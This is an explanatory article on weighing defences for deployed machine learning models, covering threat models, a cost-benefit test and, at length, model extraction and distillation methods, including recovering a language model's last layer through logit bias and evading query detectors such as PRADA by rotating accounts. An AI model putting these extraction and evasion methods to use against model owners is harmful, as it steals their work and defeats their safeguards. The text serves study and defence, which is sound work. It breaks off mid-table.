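# Which threats to deployed machine learning models justify protection, and when public models need none

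## When a threat to a model is worth defending against

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts over many examples until the program's outputs are good enough to use. Training can be very expensive, but running the finished model is cheap by comparison, and anyone with the weights and accompanying code can do it. A deployed model is one in use, whether it filters a company's email or answers questions from millions of people. Deployment exposes the model to people its owner does not know, some of whom may want to copy it, steal it, feed it misleading inputs or corrupt the data it learns from.

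The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,354 references on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Much of this research is about whether an attack is possible, but an owner with a budget has to decide whether preventing it is worth the cost.

Whether a threat is worth defending against depends a good deal on how the owner exposes the model, which can happen in three ways. The owner can keep the weights on a server and offer a network interface (an API) that takes a user's input and returns an output. The owner can ship a copy inside a phone, a camera or a car, where the model runs without a server but the weights sit in hardware that somebody else controls. Or the owner can publish the weights for anyone to download. *PRISM* (2024), a framework for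 the safety of openly released models, calls a model open if users can download its trained weights and closed if they can reach it only through an API. A model can be open in this sense even if its developer withholds the training data and the code. The copy on a device fits neither definition well, because its owner means to keep it closed but every customer has the weights.

### Threat models

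A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Nobody can judge whether a machine learning model is secure without one, because a model that is safe from a stranger sending it questions may have no protection against an employee who can copy its files onto a memory stick.

An attacker usually wants to harm one of three properties of a model. Confidentiality suffers when the attacker learns something the owner meant to keep secret, such as the weights or the records in the training data. NIST notes that researchers in this field often use "privacy" for both. Integrity suffers when the model keeps working but gives the answers the attacker wants. Availability suffers when the model becomes too slow or too inaccurate to use. For generative systems, which produce text or images, Apostol Vassilev of NIST adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what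 the system will produce.

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while an attacker with white-box access has the weights. NIST defines white-box more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and calls everything between that and black-box grey-box. Researchers study white-box attackers largely because they are the worst case. A defence that works against an attacker who can see everything should also work against one who knows less.

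An attacker's capability is what the attacker can change, and it is easy to misjudge. A spammer controls the emails they send to a spam filter, but if the filter learns from messages that users report, the spammer can also influence its training by opening an account and reporting messages. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, describes a similar attack, in which someone submits legitimate antivirus software as malware so that a detector learns to block it.

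Four threats matter most for the owner of a deployed model.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Access the attacker needs | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Builds a copy of the model, exact or approximate, from its answers to queries | Queries and outputs | Confidentiality |
| Weight theft | Takes the weights themselves without permission | A way into the owner's systems, a willing insider, or a device that holds the model | Confidentiality |
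| Evasion | Changes an input so that the trained model gives the answer the attacker wants | Control of the input; seeing outputs or weights makes it easier | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves | Some influence over the training data | Integrity or availability |

Weight theft differs from the other three threats, which exploit the way models learn from data. Breaking into a server to steal a file of weights is an ordinary server break-in, and NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run models to general cybersecurity taxonomies. One variant of poisoning is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Planting a backdoor through the training data requires more from the attacker, who has to tamper with that data and later also get the trigger into the finished model's input.

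These threats can affect one another. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks and defences, Wang and Luan (2026) point out that an attacker who has extracted a copy of a model can use it to recover training data or to craft deceptive inputs for the original. The loss from extraction can therefore include the damage from a later evasion attack. One attack can also hinder another, as in an experiment they cite where a backdoor in a model made a later extraction less effective.

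### The test

Call p0 the chance of a successful attack over some period, say a year, if the owner does nothing, and p1 the chance with the defence in place. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, C the cost of the defence, and U the burden that it puts on legitimate users. The defence is worth buying when

(p0 − p1) × L > C + U

The left side is the average loss that the defence prevents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) describe the same reasoning in words in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, where defenders act when a defence costs less than the monetary impact of the attack, weighted by its likelihood, and attackers act when the benefit exceeds their costs.

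Suppose a company would lose $2 million if a competitor extracted its model. It estimates the chance of that this year at 10%, or 4% if it limits and monitors queries. The monitoring costs $50,000. Some honest customers will run into the limits, and the company values their lost time and cancelled subscriptions at $30,000. The defence lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, which is worth $120,000, and costs $80,000 in total, so the net gain is $40,000.

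A modest change in p1 can reverse that result. If the defence only reduces the risk to 7%, it prevents $60,000 of expected loss and leaves the company $20,000 worse off. This is a realistic mistake because p1 usually comes from whoever built the defence, and NIST describes a history of defences that researchers tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. An owner who takes p1 from the paper that introduced the defence should probably expect the true figure to be higher.

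Owners are most likely to leave out U, because nobody bills them for it. Marshall and colleagues suggest a minimum time between calls to a model, to slow down attackers probing it for weaknesses. This costs almost nothing to build, but it also slows down a customer with ten thousand documents to process. Adversarial training, in which the developer adds deceptive inputs with their correct labels to the training data, tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, which affects every user. Vassilev tells organisations that they will have to accept such trade-offs and set priorities by system and use case.

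Security teams often use severity ratings instead. The Microsoft guidance rates an attack as critical if it forces a wrong answer the attacker chose, and as important if it produces random wrong answers. Such ratings roughly rank L but leave out the probabilities, so an attack rated critical that nobody will attempt can deserve less money than one rated important that happens every week.

Attackers respond to defences, and each of p0 and p1 combines the chance that someone tries an attack with the chance that it works. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) treats evasion as a game between an owner and a rational adversary. Because the adversary's set-up costs are fixed, her best response is to attack at every opportunity if the expected payout per input is positive, and never to attack if it is negative. A defence that lowers the success rate but leaves attacks profitable therefore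 prevents some successes but no attempts, while a slightly stronger one that makes the expected payout negative could prevent nearly all of both. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification* (2022) models jamming in wireless networks. In its game, as the attacker's fixed cost of gathering data and building a stand-in model rises, the equilibrium shifts towards fewer attacks and a lower level of defence.

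Both results assume an attacker who calculates whether an attack is profitable. Real evaders often use cruder methods than the academic literature assumes, and people who attack out of spite or curiosity have no profit for a defense to eliminate.

### Substitution

L should count only the harm from what the attacker gains beyond what the next easiest route would provide. If a blocked attacker can get the same thing another way, the owner pays for the defence and still suffers the loss.

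If a comparable public model exists, a competitor who cannot extract the company's $2 million model would download the public one, build a rival service on it, and take $1.5 million of business anyway. Extraction then adds only $500,000 to the company's losses. Reducing the probability of extraction by six percentage points therefore saves an expected $30,000, while the defence still costs $80,000. The same defence against the same attack, which gained the company $40,000 when there was no public model, now loses it $50,000. With these probabilities and costs, the added loss L has to exceed about $1.33 million before the defence pays for itself.

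The alternative reduces L only if the attacker would actually take it, though. A public model that is much worse, or that needs a year of adaptation, reduces L only slightly, and if a competitor would give up without the attack, L stays the same. The alternative can also be another route to the same model. Tight query limits on a server achieve little if the company ships the same weights, poorly protected, inside a phone app. In the extreme case, the owner has already published the weights, so nobody needs to extract the model.

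Researchers developed a close relative of this idea for a larger question, whether publishing powerful models endangers society. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of the analysis:

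1. Specify the threat model.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The harm there falls on the public, while the L in a company's budget falls on the company. The second step serves the same purpose in both cases, but people often skip it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models, even though an open model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. Without this comparison, an estimate of harm is only an upper bound on L. The comparison also goes out of date, since each better public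 model gives attackers a better alternative and leaves the owner of a private model with less to protect.

### Where the test is weak

Some of the loss falls on people other than the owner. A pedestrian may be hurt if somebody tricks a car into ignoring a stop sign, and patients lose privacy if somebody reconstructs their medical records from a diagnostic model. An owner who counts only lost revenue and legal bills will set L too low and buy too little protection. A regulator could apply the same inequality with everyone's losses in L and get a different answer, even if both calculated correctly. NIST declines to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends too much on the application.

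The test is also hard to apply to catastrophic losses. If a defence lowers the chance of a billion-dollar disaster from 0.1% to 0.05% (again, invented numbers), the test values it at $500,000. The value would be $5 million if the true probabilities were ten times higher, and $50,000 if they were ten times lower. When a disaster has never happened, no one can measure its probability precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so the result reflects whatever probabilities the user assumed. Averages are also a poor guide for a company that the first such disaster would bankrupt.

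This problem is worse when the loss is permanent. The owner of a spam filter can wait to see how much spam gets through and then buy a better defence, but once a thief has copied secret weights, a later defence can't undo the theft. There is therefore a case for defending against permanent losses earlier than the inequality alone would justify, though how much earlier is a matter of judgement.

Owners also do not know how likely even mundane attacks are. Companies have little reason to publicise the attacks they suffer, and they may not notice all of them. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how detectable an attack on their system would be, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread evenly around 50, as they would if respondents were guessing, and the researchers left the question out of their analysis.

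### How much access outsiders have

There is decent evidence about one ingredient of p0, the attacker's access, because practitioners know who can reach their systems. Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, Grosse and colleagues put 43 questions to people who work directly with machine learning models. They recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and Slack communities, did not pay them, and did not screen for a background in security. They did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with something like ChatGPT. Of the 271 people who replied, 201 answered every question. About half the respondents had models in production, and each respondent answered for one project.

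Of these respondents, 39.5% said outsiders could query their model and 48.1% said outsiders could not. Only 7.7% had a publicly available model, and 6.6% had training data that outsiders could access. The two most common arrangements were letting outsiders only send queries and see the outputs (32.8%) and giving them no access (25.1%).

The researchers then compared these answers with what six well-studied attacks require. Four were poisoning, backdoors, evasion and extraction (which they call model stealing). The other two target the training data: membership inference, which establishes whether a particular record was in it, and attribute inference, which deduces properties of the data from the weights. For each attack, some systems in the sample gave outsiders the necessary access. All six apply in practice in that sense, though this does not mean that anyone had carried them out against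 these systems.

Outsiders had what they needed for black-box evasion in 34.6% of cases, for white-box evasion in only 4.1%, and for model extraction in 35.3%. In 4.1% of the sample, outsiders could have extracted the model but also had access to the model itself, so extraction would have been pointless. Backdoors require access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, which 4.7% of respondents allowed.

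Research is often more generous to the attacker than these owners are. The clearest mismatch concerns the number of queries. Grosse and colleagues set their respondents' answers beside the requirements of 40 papers on extraction:

| Queries | Extraction papers that need this many | Respondents who allow outsiders this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
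| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Most papers fall in the middle of the table, where there are hardly any systems, because owners either allow outsiders only a handful of queries or do not count them. Attackers can make enough queries to run any attack in the literature against a system in the bottom row, but its owner can easily add a limit. C is therefore small there, and the decision depends on U.

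Poisoning research shows a similar gap between assumptions and practice. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Few respondents took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources. They tended to use either a lot of public data or none.

However, the 6.6% figure for openly accessible training data probably understates the exposure to poisoning. It covers access to the finished dataset, but an attacker can tamper with a public website before the model's owner collects data from it. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, one in ten had still taken more than three quarters of it from public sources. Almost half of all respondents (48.1%) started from somebody else's model and trained it further, so their models could inherit whatever its maker, or an attacker who tampered with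 it earlier, had put in it.

In this sample, neither general security knowledge nor knowledge of AI security correlated with how much access outsiders had to the model, its outputs or its training data. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may determine access instead. If so, most owners decide how exposed their model is when they design the product, before anyone has drawn up a threat model.

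The sample leans towards Europe, North America and English speakers, and the researchers estimated a margin of error of around 6%. The answers are self-reported, so they cover only the routes that practitioners know about, and real exposure may be higher. The answers are more than three years old. Recruitment ended about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and the survey deliberately excluded people who only used such systems. Although the survey is good evidence about classifiers and forecasting models inside companies in 2023, it is weak evidence about the commercial language models that later dominated the discussion.

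Newer surveys do not fill the gap. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. They report that concern about attacks on models is associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. With 12 people and six statistical tests, this is a hint at most. The p-values for security background, 0.017 and 0.035, would not be significant after the usual correction for running several tests, which Grosse and colleagues applied to their results.

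Official statistics have larger samples but cover business use of AI in general, from a shop with a chatbot subscription to a bank that trains its own fraud detector. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, carried out the fieldwork for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) between August and December 2025. According to a summary on the business advice site nibusinessinfo, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those had security measures for its risks.

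Security vendors ask about attacks more directly, but their figures are hard to use. In Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, 34% of respondents named risks to model integrity, such as poisoning, among their top concerns, and 61% named the exposure of sensitive data, but these figures don't measure how often attacks happen. BetaNews' *One in four organizations victims of AI data poisoning* reports a survey by IO, an information security platform, of more than 3,000 security managers in the UK and the US, in which 26% of organisations said they had suffered data poisoning within a year. Only 6.6% of the practitioners in the 2023 survey said that outsiders could reach their training data. The figures do not strictly contradict each other, because attackers can poison public sources and the two groups of respondents differ. Still, an owner who used 26% as p0 would buy almost any defence on offer,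 even though the managers surveyed may have counted quite different events as poisoning.

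## Copying a model by querying it

How close an extracted copy has to be to the original depends on what the attacker wants it for.

### Three kinds of copy

Some attackers want the weights themselves, or numbers very close to them. Others want a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input, whatever its weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) call this fidelity in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The easiest goal is a copy that matches the original's accuracy on its task but may make different mistakes.

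Models with identical weights give identical outputs, and models with identical outputs are equally accurate, but neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose the original and the copy each classify 80% of images correctly. If they never misclassify the same image, they disagree on 40% of images. Such disagreement doesn't matter to a competitor who wants to sell an image classifier, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to get malware past a detector, because they need to find that detector's particular mistakes. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a copy can be more accurate than the original while matching it poorly.

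### Solving for the weights

An attacker can recover the weights of the simplest models with school algebra. A logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no questions, multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results along with a constant called the bias. It then turns the sum z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The attacker can recover z from p by computing the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each probability the service returns therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with n features has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough.

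With two features, the attacker needs three queries:

| Input | Returned probability | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | bias = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | bias + first weight = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.881 | 2 | bias + second weight = 2 |

The bias is −1 and the weights are 1 and 3. The attacker can now calculate the model's output for (1, 1) without querying the model. The log-odds are −1 + 1 + 3 = 3, which gives a probability of 0.953.

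Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on public datasets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the price Google then charged for predictions, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, n, so training on more data doesn't make a model more expensive to copy. Ordinary customers also have a motive to extract the model, since anyone who needs more than n + 1 predictions can save money by running their own copy.

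The attack also worked on commercial services, though only against models the researchers had put there themselves. They used 650 queries to copy a handwritten-digit recogniser on Amazon's service, which took 70 seconds and cost $0.07. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions, give no equations to solve. To copy them, the researchers changed one feature at a time and watched the returned confidence score. A change in the score usually meant that the input had gone down a different branch. Copying a credit-risk tree on BigML, another prediction service, took 1,150 queries.

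A copy can also reduce the number of queries needed for a different attack. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to extract an approximate copy of a face recogniser trained on 40 people, then reconstructed recognisable faces of all 40 from the copy. Doing this by querying the original directly would have taken around 800,000 queries.

Neural networks are harder to copy because their outputs depend nonlinearly on their weights. A solver can only search for weights that closely reproduce the recorded answers, and the weights it finds may not match them perfectly. For a small network with 2,225 unknowns, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. Later researchers recovered somewhat deeper networks almost exactly, but mostly by exploiting the properties of one activation function, the ReLU.

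Carlini and colleagues list reasons why these methods do not scale to commercial language models. The attacks need to change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes, which is impossible with text because words are discrete. Language models also contain components that the attacks cannot handle, return answers with limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers have recovered this way. An attacker who wants to copy a large network therefore usually trains a new model on its answers instead of trying to recover its weights.

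### Training a copy on the answers

To copy a model this way, an attacker needs inputs to send it. Wang and Luan distinguish attackers who have data related to the original model's training set, or a substitute for it, from attackers who have neither. Attackers with neither have to synthesise their queries, and use the model's outputs to improve them.

In Knockoff nets, a 2019 attack on image classifiers, the attacker starts with a public network that already recognises everyday objects and trains it as a substitute for the target. The attacker sends the target many photographs unrelated to its task and trains the network on the probabilities it returns. This doesn't require knowing what the target is for. Given a photograph of a teapot, a bird classifier will still spread its probabilities over 200 species, and the pattern helps to show how it sorts images.

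Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack against five classifiers, using 100,000 photographs from the public ImageNet collection:

| What the original classifies | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in 256 categories | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| 200 bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Retina scans, in 5 classes of diabetic eye disease | 71.1% | 53.5% |
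| 43 traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 94.6% | 88.2% |

Each copy kept between 75% and 97% of its original's accuracy. Overlap in subject matter with ImageNet does not explain the differences, because ImageNet has no categories for retina scans or traffic signs, yet the traffic-sign copy was among the best and the retina copy was the worst.

These conditions favoured the attacker, because all five originals were adapted from the same public network that the attacker started from. When Atli and colleagues instead attacked a traffic-sign classifier that had its own design and was trained from scratch, the original scored 91.5% and the copy only 54.5%. With a similar change to the classifier of animals and vehicles, the original scored 84.5% and the copy 61.4%. A difference in design harmed the copy much less when both sides had built on public networks, and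 a traffic-sign copy of that kind still scored 90.1%. Both sides' use of public networks therefore seems to have mattered more than a matching design, although the models trained from scratch also differed in other ways.

The attack also worked less well when the target returned only its top answer instead of a probability for every class. The accuracy of the copied bird classifier fell from 54.8% to 18.0%, and that of the copied 256-category classifier from 68.5% to 41.9%. The traffic-sign copy barely changed, from 92.4% to 91.6%. Atli and colleagues attribute the differences to the number of classes, since a single label out of 200 discards more information than a single label out of five. This is plausible but doesn't fit their figures very well, because the copy of the ten-class model dropped from 71.1% to 53.6%, a loss they describe as low or zero.

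Less varied queries produced even worse copies. When the attacker sent the other four classifiers retina scans instead of ImageNet photographs, the copies scored between 3.9% and 41.9%.

### The last layer of a production language model

Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a commercial language model through its interface, though nobody has recovered a whole one this way. A language model turns each prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix W to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The logits determine how likely each token is to come next. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the LLaMA models, it has 32,000 tokens, while h is between 4,096 and 8,192.

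Because of this difference, an attacker can work out h from the logits. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Each answer is a list of three logits, which can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. All the points lie on a single plane because W has only two columns to combine, so someone who plots enough of them can conclude that h is 2. With a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and stacks the answers as rows of a large matrix. The matrix's rank, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of earlier rows, rises with each new prompt until it reaches h. Rounding errors distort this count, so in practice the attacker computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the answers spread in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they suddenly become tiny. For Pythia-1.4B, a public model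 with an h of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

The same calculation also yields W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. The outputs alone do not determine that matrix, because a different W with correspondingly different hidden vectors would produce the same logits.

Commercial services did not show their full logits, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logit of any token they chose. A large bias pushes an unlikely token into the top five. The attacker can do this to four tokens at a time, compare them with a fixed reference token, subtract the bias, and repeat until the whole vocabulary is covered. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models:

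| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five values of h were correct. The researchers extracted the last layer of only the first two models, to keep the weights of the others safe, and deleted what they had taken. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

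The owner probably loses little from this attack. The value of h gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which companies like to keep secret. But Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and no obvious way to extract the layers before it. They leave open whether such attacks threaten a developer more than ordinary distillation already does.

### Copying a language model from its text

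An API that returns only text doesn't expose logits, but an attacker can still train a model on the text. The distillation campaigns against commercial language models do this on a large scale. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six versions of the attack under the same conditions. Each used 1,000 queries to copy a Llama model with 70 billion weights, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion.

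The simplest version, which trains the copy on the original's unaltered responses, averaged 61.1% across six standard tests. None of the others did noticeably better, and two of the most elaborate did worse, at 57.4% and 55.8%. Copies with the same accuracy can still differ in fidelity, which is how closely their responses resemble the original's. An attack called Model Leeching, which discards the text surrounding the answer, also scored 61.1%. But on a fidelity measure where identical texts score 1, it reached only 0.07, against 0.34 for the simplest version.

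More queries did not help. The plain attack scored 60.7% with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000. The most likely reason is that the smaller Llama model could already do most of these tests before it was trained on any answers. If so, the benchmark compares attacks fairly but is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains, which is only the improvement over the public model they started from.

### Coarser answers

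The simplest defence is to return less information. If the service in the two-feature example rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, it would return 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The attacker would then calculate a bias of −0.85 and weights of 0.85 and 3.04, which is still a decent copy. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not weaken their attack on models with several classes. Rounding to two or three did, but the attack was still far more accurate than one that uses only labels.

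Returning only the label is a stronger measure, but the attacker can still move the input gradually from (0, 0) towards (0, 1) and watch for the answer to flip from no to yes. It flips a third of the way along, so the second weight is three times the size of the bias and has the opposite sign. Repeating this for each feature gives all the weights up to a common scale. On simple models like this, the attack took about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many as solving equations, while a method that retrained a copy on well-chosen inputs reached 99% agreement with the original after 827 queries. For small neural networks, extraction from labels alone took about 108,200 queries per model, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that it would still be cheaper than paying for predictions.

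Returning only labels can deter a customer who wants to copy a model to avoid fees, at least when the model is complicated, but it is less likely to stop someone with more at stake, such as a fraudster studying a fraud detector. It also hides the model's confidence from every honest user, so a doctor cannot tell a diagnosis rated at 51% from one rated at 99%.

Owners of language models may have a less disruptive compromise. Removing the logit bias setting would block the attack on the last layer, but customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as forcing the output into a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers set a bias or see log-probabilities, but not both in the same query. This restriction makes the attack about ten times as expensive, and most customers would probably not miss the combination. Neither measure affects an attacker who trains a model on the text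 output.

### Query limits

A limit on queries works only if an attacker needs more of them than an honest customer does. It is useless for a small logistic regression that can be copied with 41 queries, since a limit below 41 would also turn away most customers. A limit works better against the Knockoff nets attack, because Atli and colleagues used 100,000 queries for it and few people have that many photographs to classify.

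An attacker can respond by opening more accounts. An owner could make this expensive by charging every customer in advance for 100,000 queries or more, but Atli and colleagues object that this would exclude anyone who couldn't afford the fee. They expect rate limits and identity checks to slow extraction down without preventing it. A delay may be enough for an owner whose model goes out of date quickly, since a copy that takes a year to build is worth little if the original has been replaced by then.

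### Detection

An owner can also try to recognise an attacker's queries and refuse to answer them. The Knockoff nets attack sends pictures unrelated to the target's task, so Atli and colleagues trained a second classifier to separate the target's own kind of data from ImageNet photographs, and used it to filter queries before they reached the model. It caught 99% of the attacker's queries to the retina and traffic-sign classifiers, 96% for animals and vehicles, and 93% for birds, and it did equally well when the attacker used a different photograph collection. The filter takes little compute to train, and because it judges every query separately, opening several accounts doesn't help an attacker avoid it.

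The bird filter also wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate queries. If a service received a million honest queries and 100,000 hostile ones, the filter would block 93,000 of the hostile queries and 70,000 of the honest ones. The filter was close to useless for the classifier with 256 everyday categories, which resemble ImageNet's. It caught 63% of hostile queries but also flagged 44% of honest ones. The honest queries in these tests came from the same datasets as the training images, so real customers' blurred and badly framed photographs would probably trigger more false alarms.

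The filter cannot detect an attacker whose data resembles the target's. Someone who sends bird photographs to a bird classifier looks like a customer, and Atli and colleagues argue that no detector of unusual inputs can tell the two apart. Such data also tends to produce a better copy. They consider this attacker realistic because public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply images of almost anything. They conclude that owners should look into deterrents such as watermarks, which can expose a copy after it has been made.

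Other detectors look for patterns across all the queries from one client. PRADA, a well-known example, checks whether the distances between a client's queries are distributed as they would be in normal use. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports that PRADA's detection rate falls significantly when the attacker rotates queries among several clients.

For language models, Liu and colleagues tested PRADA and two other detectors on batches of 50 queries. When an attack generated its questions from templates and follow-ups, PRADA missed every batch and the other two caught them all. None of the three caught more than 5% of the batches when the attacker sent questions from a fixed pool, most of which real users had written. PRADA also flagged one of the four honest batches. The other two flagged none, but a detector that wrongly flags half of all honest batches would still pass four in a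 row about 6% of the time. Detection of this kind may stop an attacker who automates the writing of questions, but one who downloads a public collection of them can avoid it.

### Altered answers

Finally, the owner can alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. This is hard to do without also making them less useful to legitimate users, and in some applications, such as malware detection, a deliberately wrong answer may be unacceptable.

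In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off for nine defences. The original was a Qwen language model with 14 billion weights, and Jiang made the copy by training a Qwen model half that size on 10,000 of the original's answers. The table shows scores on a competition mathematics test. In the last column, all figures except the first and last come from applying Jiang's percentage losses to the original's score.

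| Defence | Copy's score | Score of the answers honest users get |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | about 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | about 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | about 68% |
| Reasoning removed, final answer only | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that did much damage to the copy, but it damaged the service even more. It also protected only mathematics. The copy scored 93.9% in programming, slightly higher than the 91.5% it reached with no defence, perhaps because a program contains most of the reasoning that went into it. In mathematics the copy was worse than the public model it started from, so an attacker who tested it could discard it and lose only the cost of the attempt.

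Jiang tested only one pair of related models and an attacker who trusted every answer. Unrelated models might be harder to copy. A more careful attacker could check the mathematics and discard wrong answers, which would make deliberate errors even less effective. Jiang compared each defence with the copy made without one, not with the public model the attacker started from, so it is unclear how much of the 67.8% came from the original's answers. If little of it did, most defences had little to remove.

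Researchers have since designed subtler alterations, meant to spoil the training while leaving the answers useful. Liu and colleagues tried three of them against three attacks. Antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of a copy trained on generated questions from 63.3% to 59.8%, but it changed the copy's accuracy by less than a percentage point against the simplest attack and slightly improved the copy in the third. Trace Rewriting was more consistent but never lowered the copy's accuracy by a full point. The benchmark does not measure how these alterations affect honest users. But a defence that lowers a copy's accuracy by less than a point hardly changes the probability or size of the owner's loss, so it would be worth using only if it had almost no drawbacks.

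## Distillation campaigns against commercial language models

In 2026, several American AI companies accused competitors of distilling their language models on a scale far beyond the experiments above. Liu and colleagues copied a model with 1,000 queries, while Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July to one Chinese company. Most of the evidence comes from the accusing companies, which have a commercial interest in stopping the practice whether or not it does the wider damage they describe.

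### What a copy learns from answers and reasoning

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. To distil one, a copier collects prompts and the model's answers, then trains another model, the student, to predict those answers. Each training step adjusts the student's weights to make the original model's tokens slightly more likely. After enough examples, the student also answers new prompts more like the original would.

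Suppose a question is what 12 pens cost at three for £2. A student model trained only on the answer, "£8", learns that this question goes with this answer. If its training text also explains that 12 pens make four groups of three, and that four times £2 is £8, it can learn a method that works for 15 pens too. Each step is easier to predict than the answer would be from the question alone, and the student can later generate similar steps itself. This may be why removing the reasoning hurt the copy's mathematics so much in Jiang's experiment.

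Many commercial models write out their reasoning before they answer. This record, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can contain information that the final answer leaves out, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It may show how the model split up a problem, chose a tool or corrected a mistake. Providers therefore tend to show customers a summary at most and send the trace in encrypted form. The customer's software returns the encrypted block with the next request, so the model can continue its earlier reasoning without the provider storing the trace.

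A copier can also have the stronger model write exercises for the student model, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the scores. Hiding the stronger model's reasoning does not prevent either use.

### What the companies allege

Anthropic published its first detailed accusations in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and counted over 150,000 exchanges (each a prompt and its response) by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

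Anthropic attributed the campaigns with high confidence, based on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' sightings of the same actors on their platforms. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product roadmap. The post describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders largely have to trust the attributions.

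Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers got around this through proxy services, which open accounts under false identities and resell the access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven developers, with much larger counts for some of them:

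| Developer and its models | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
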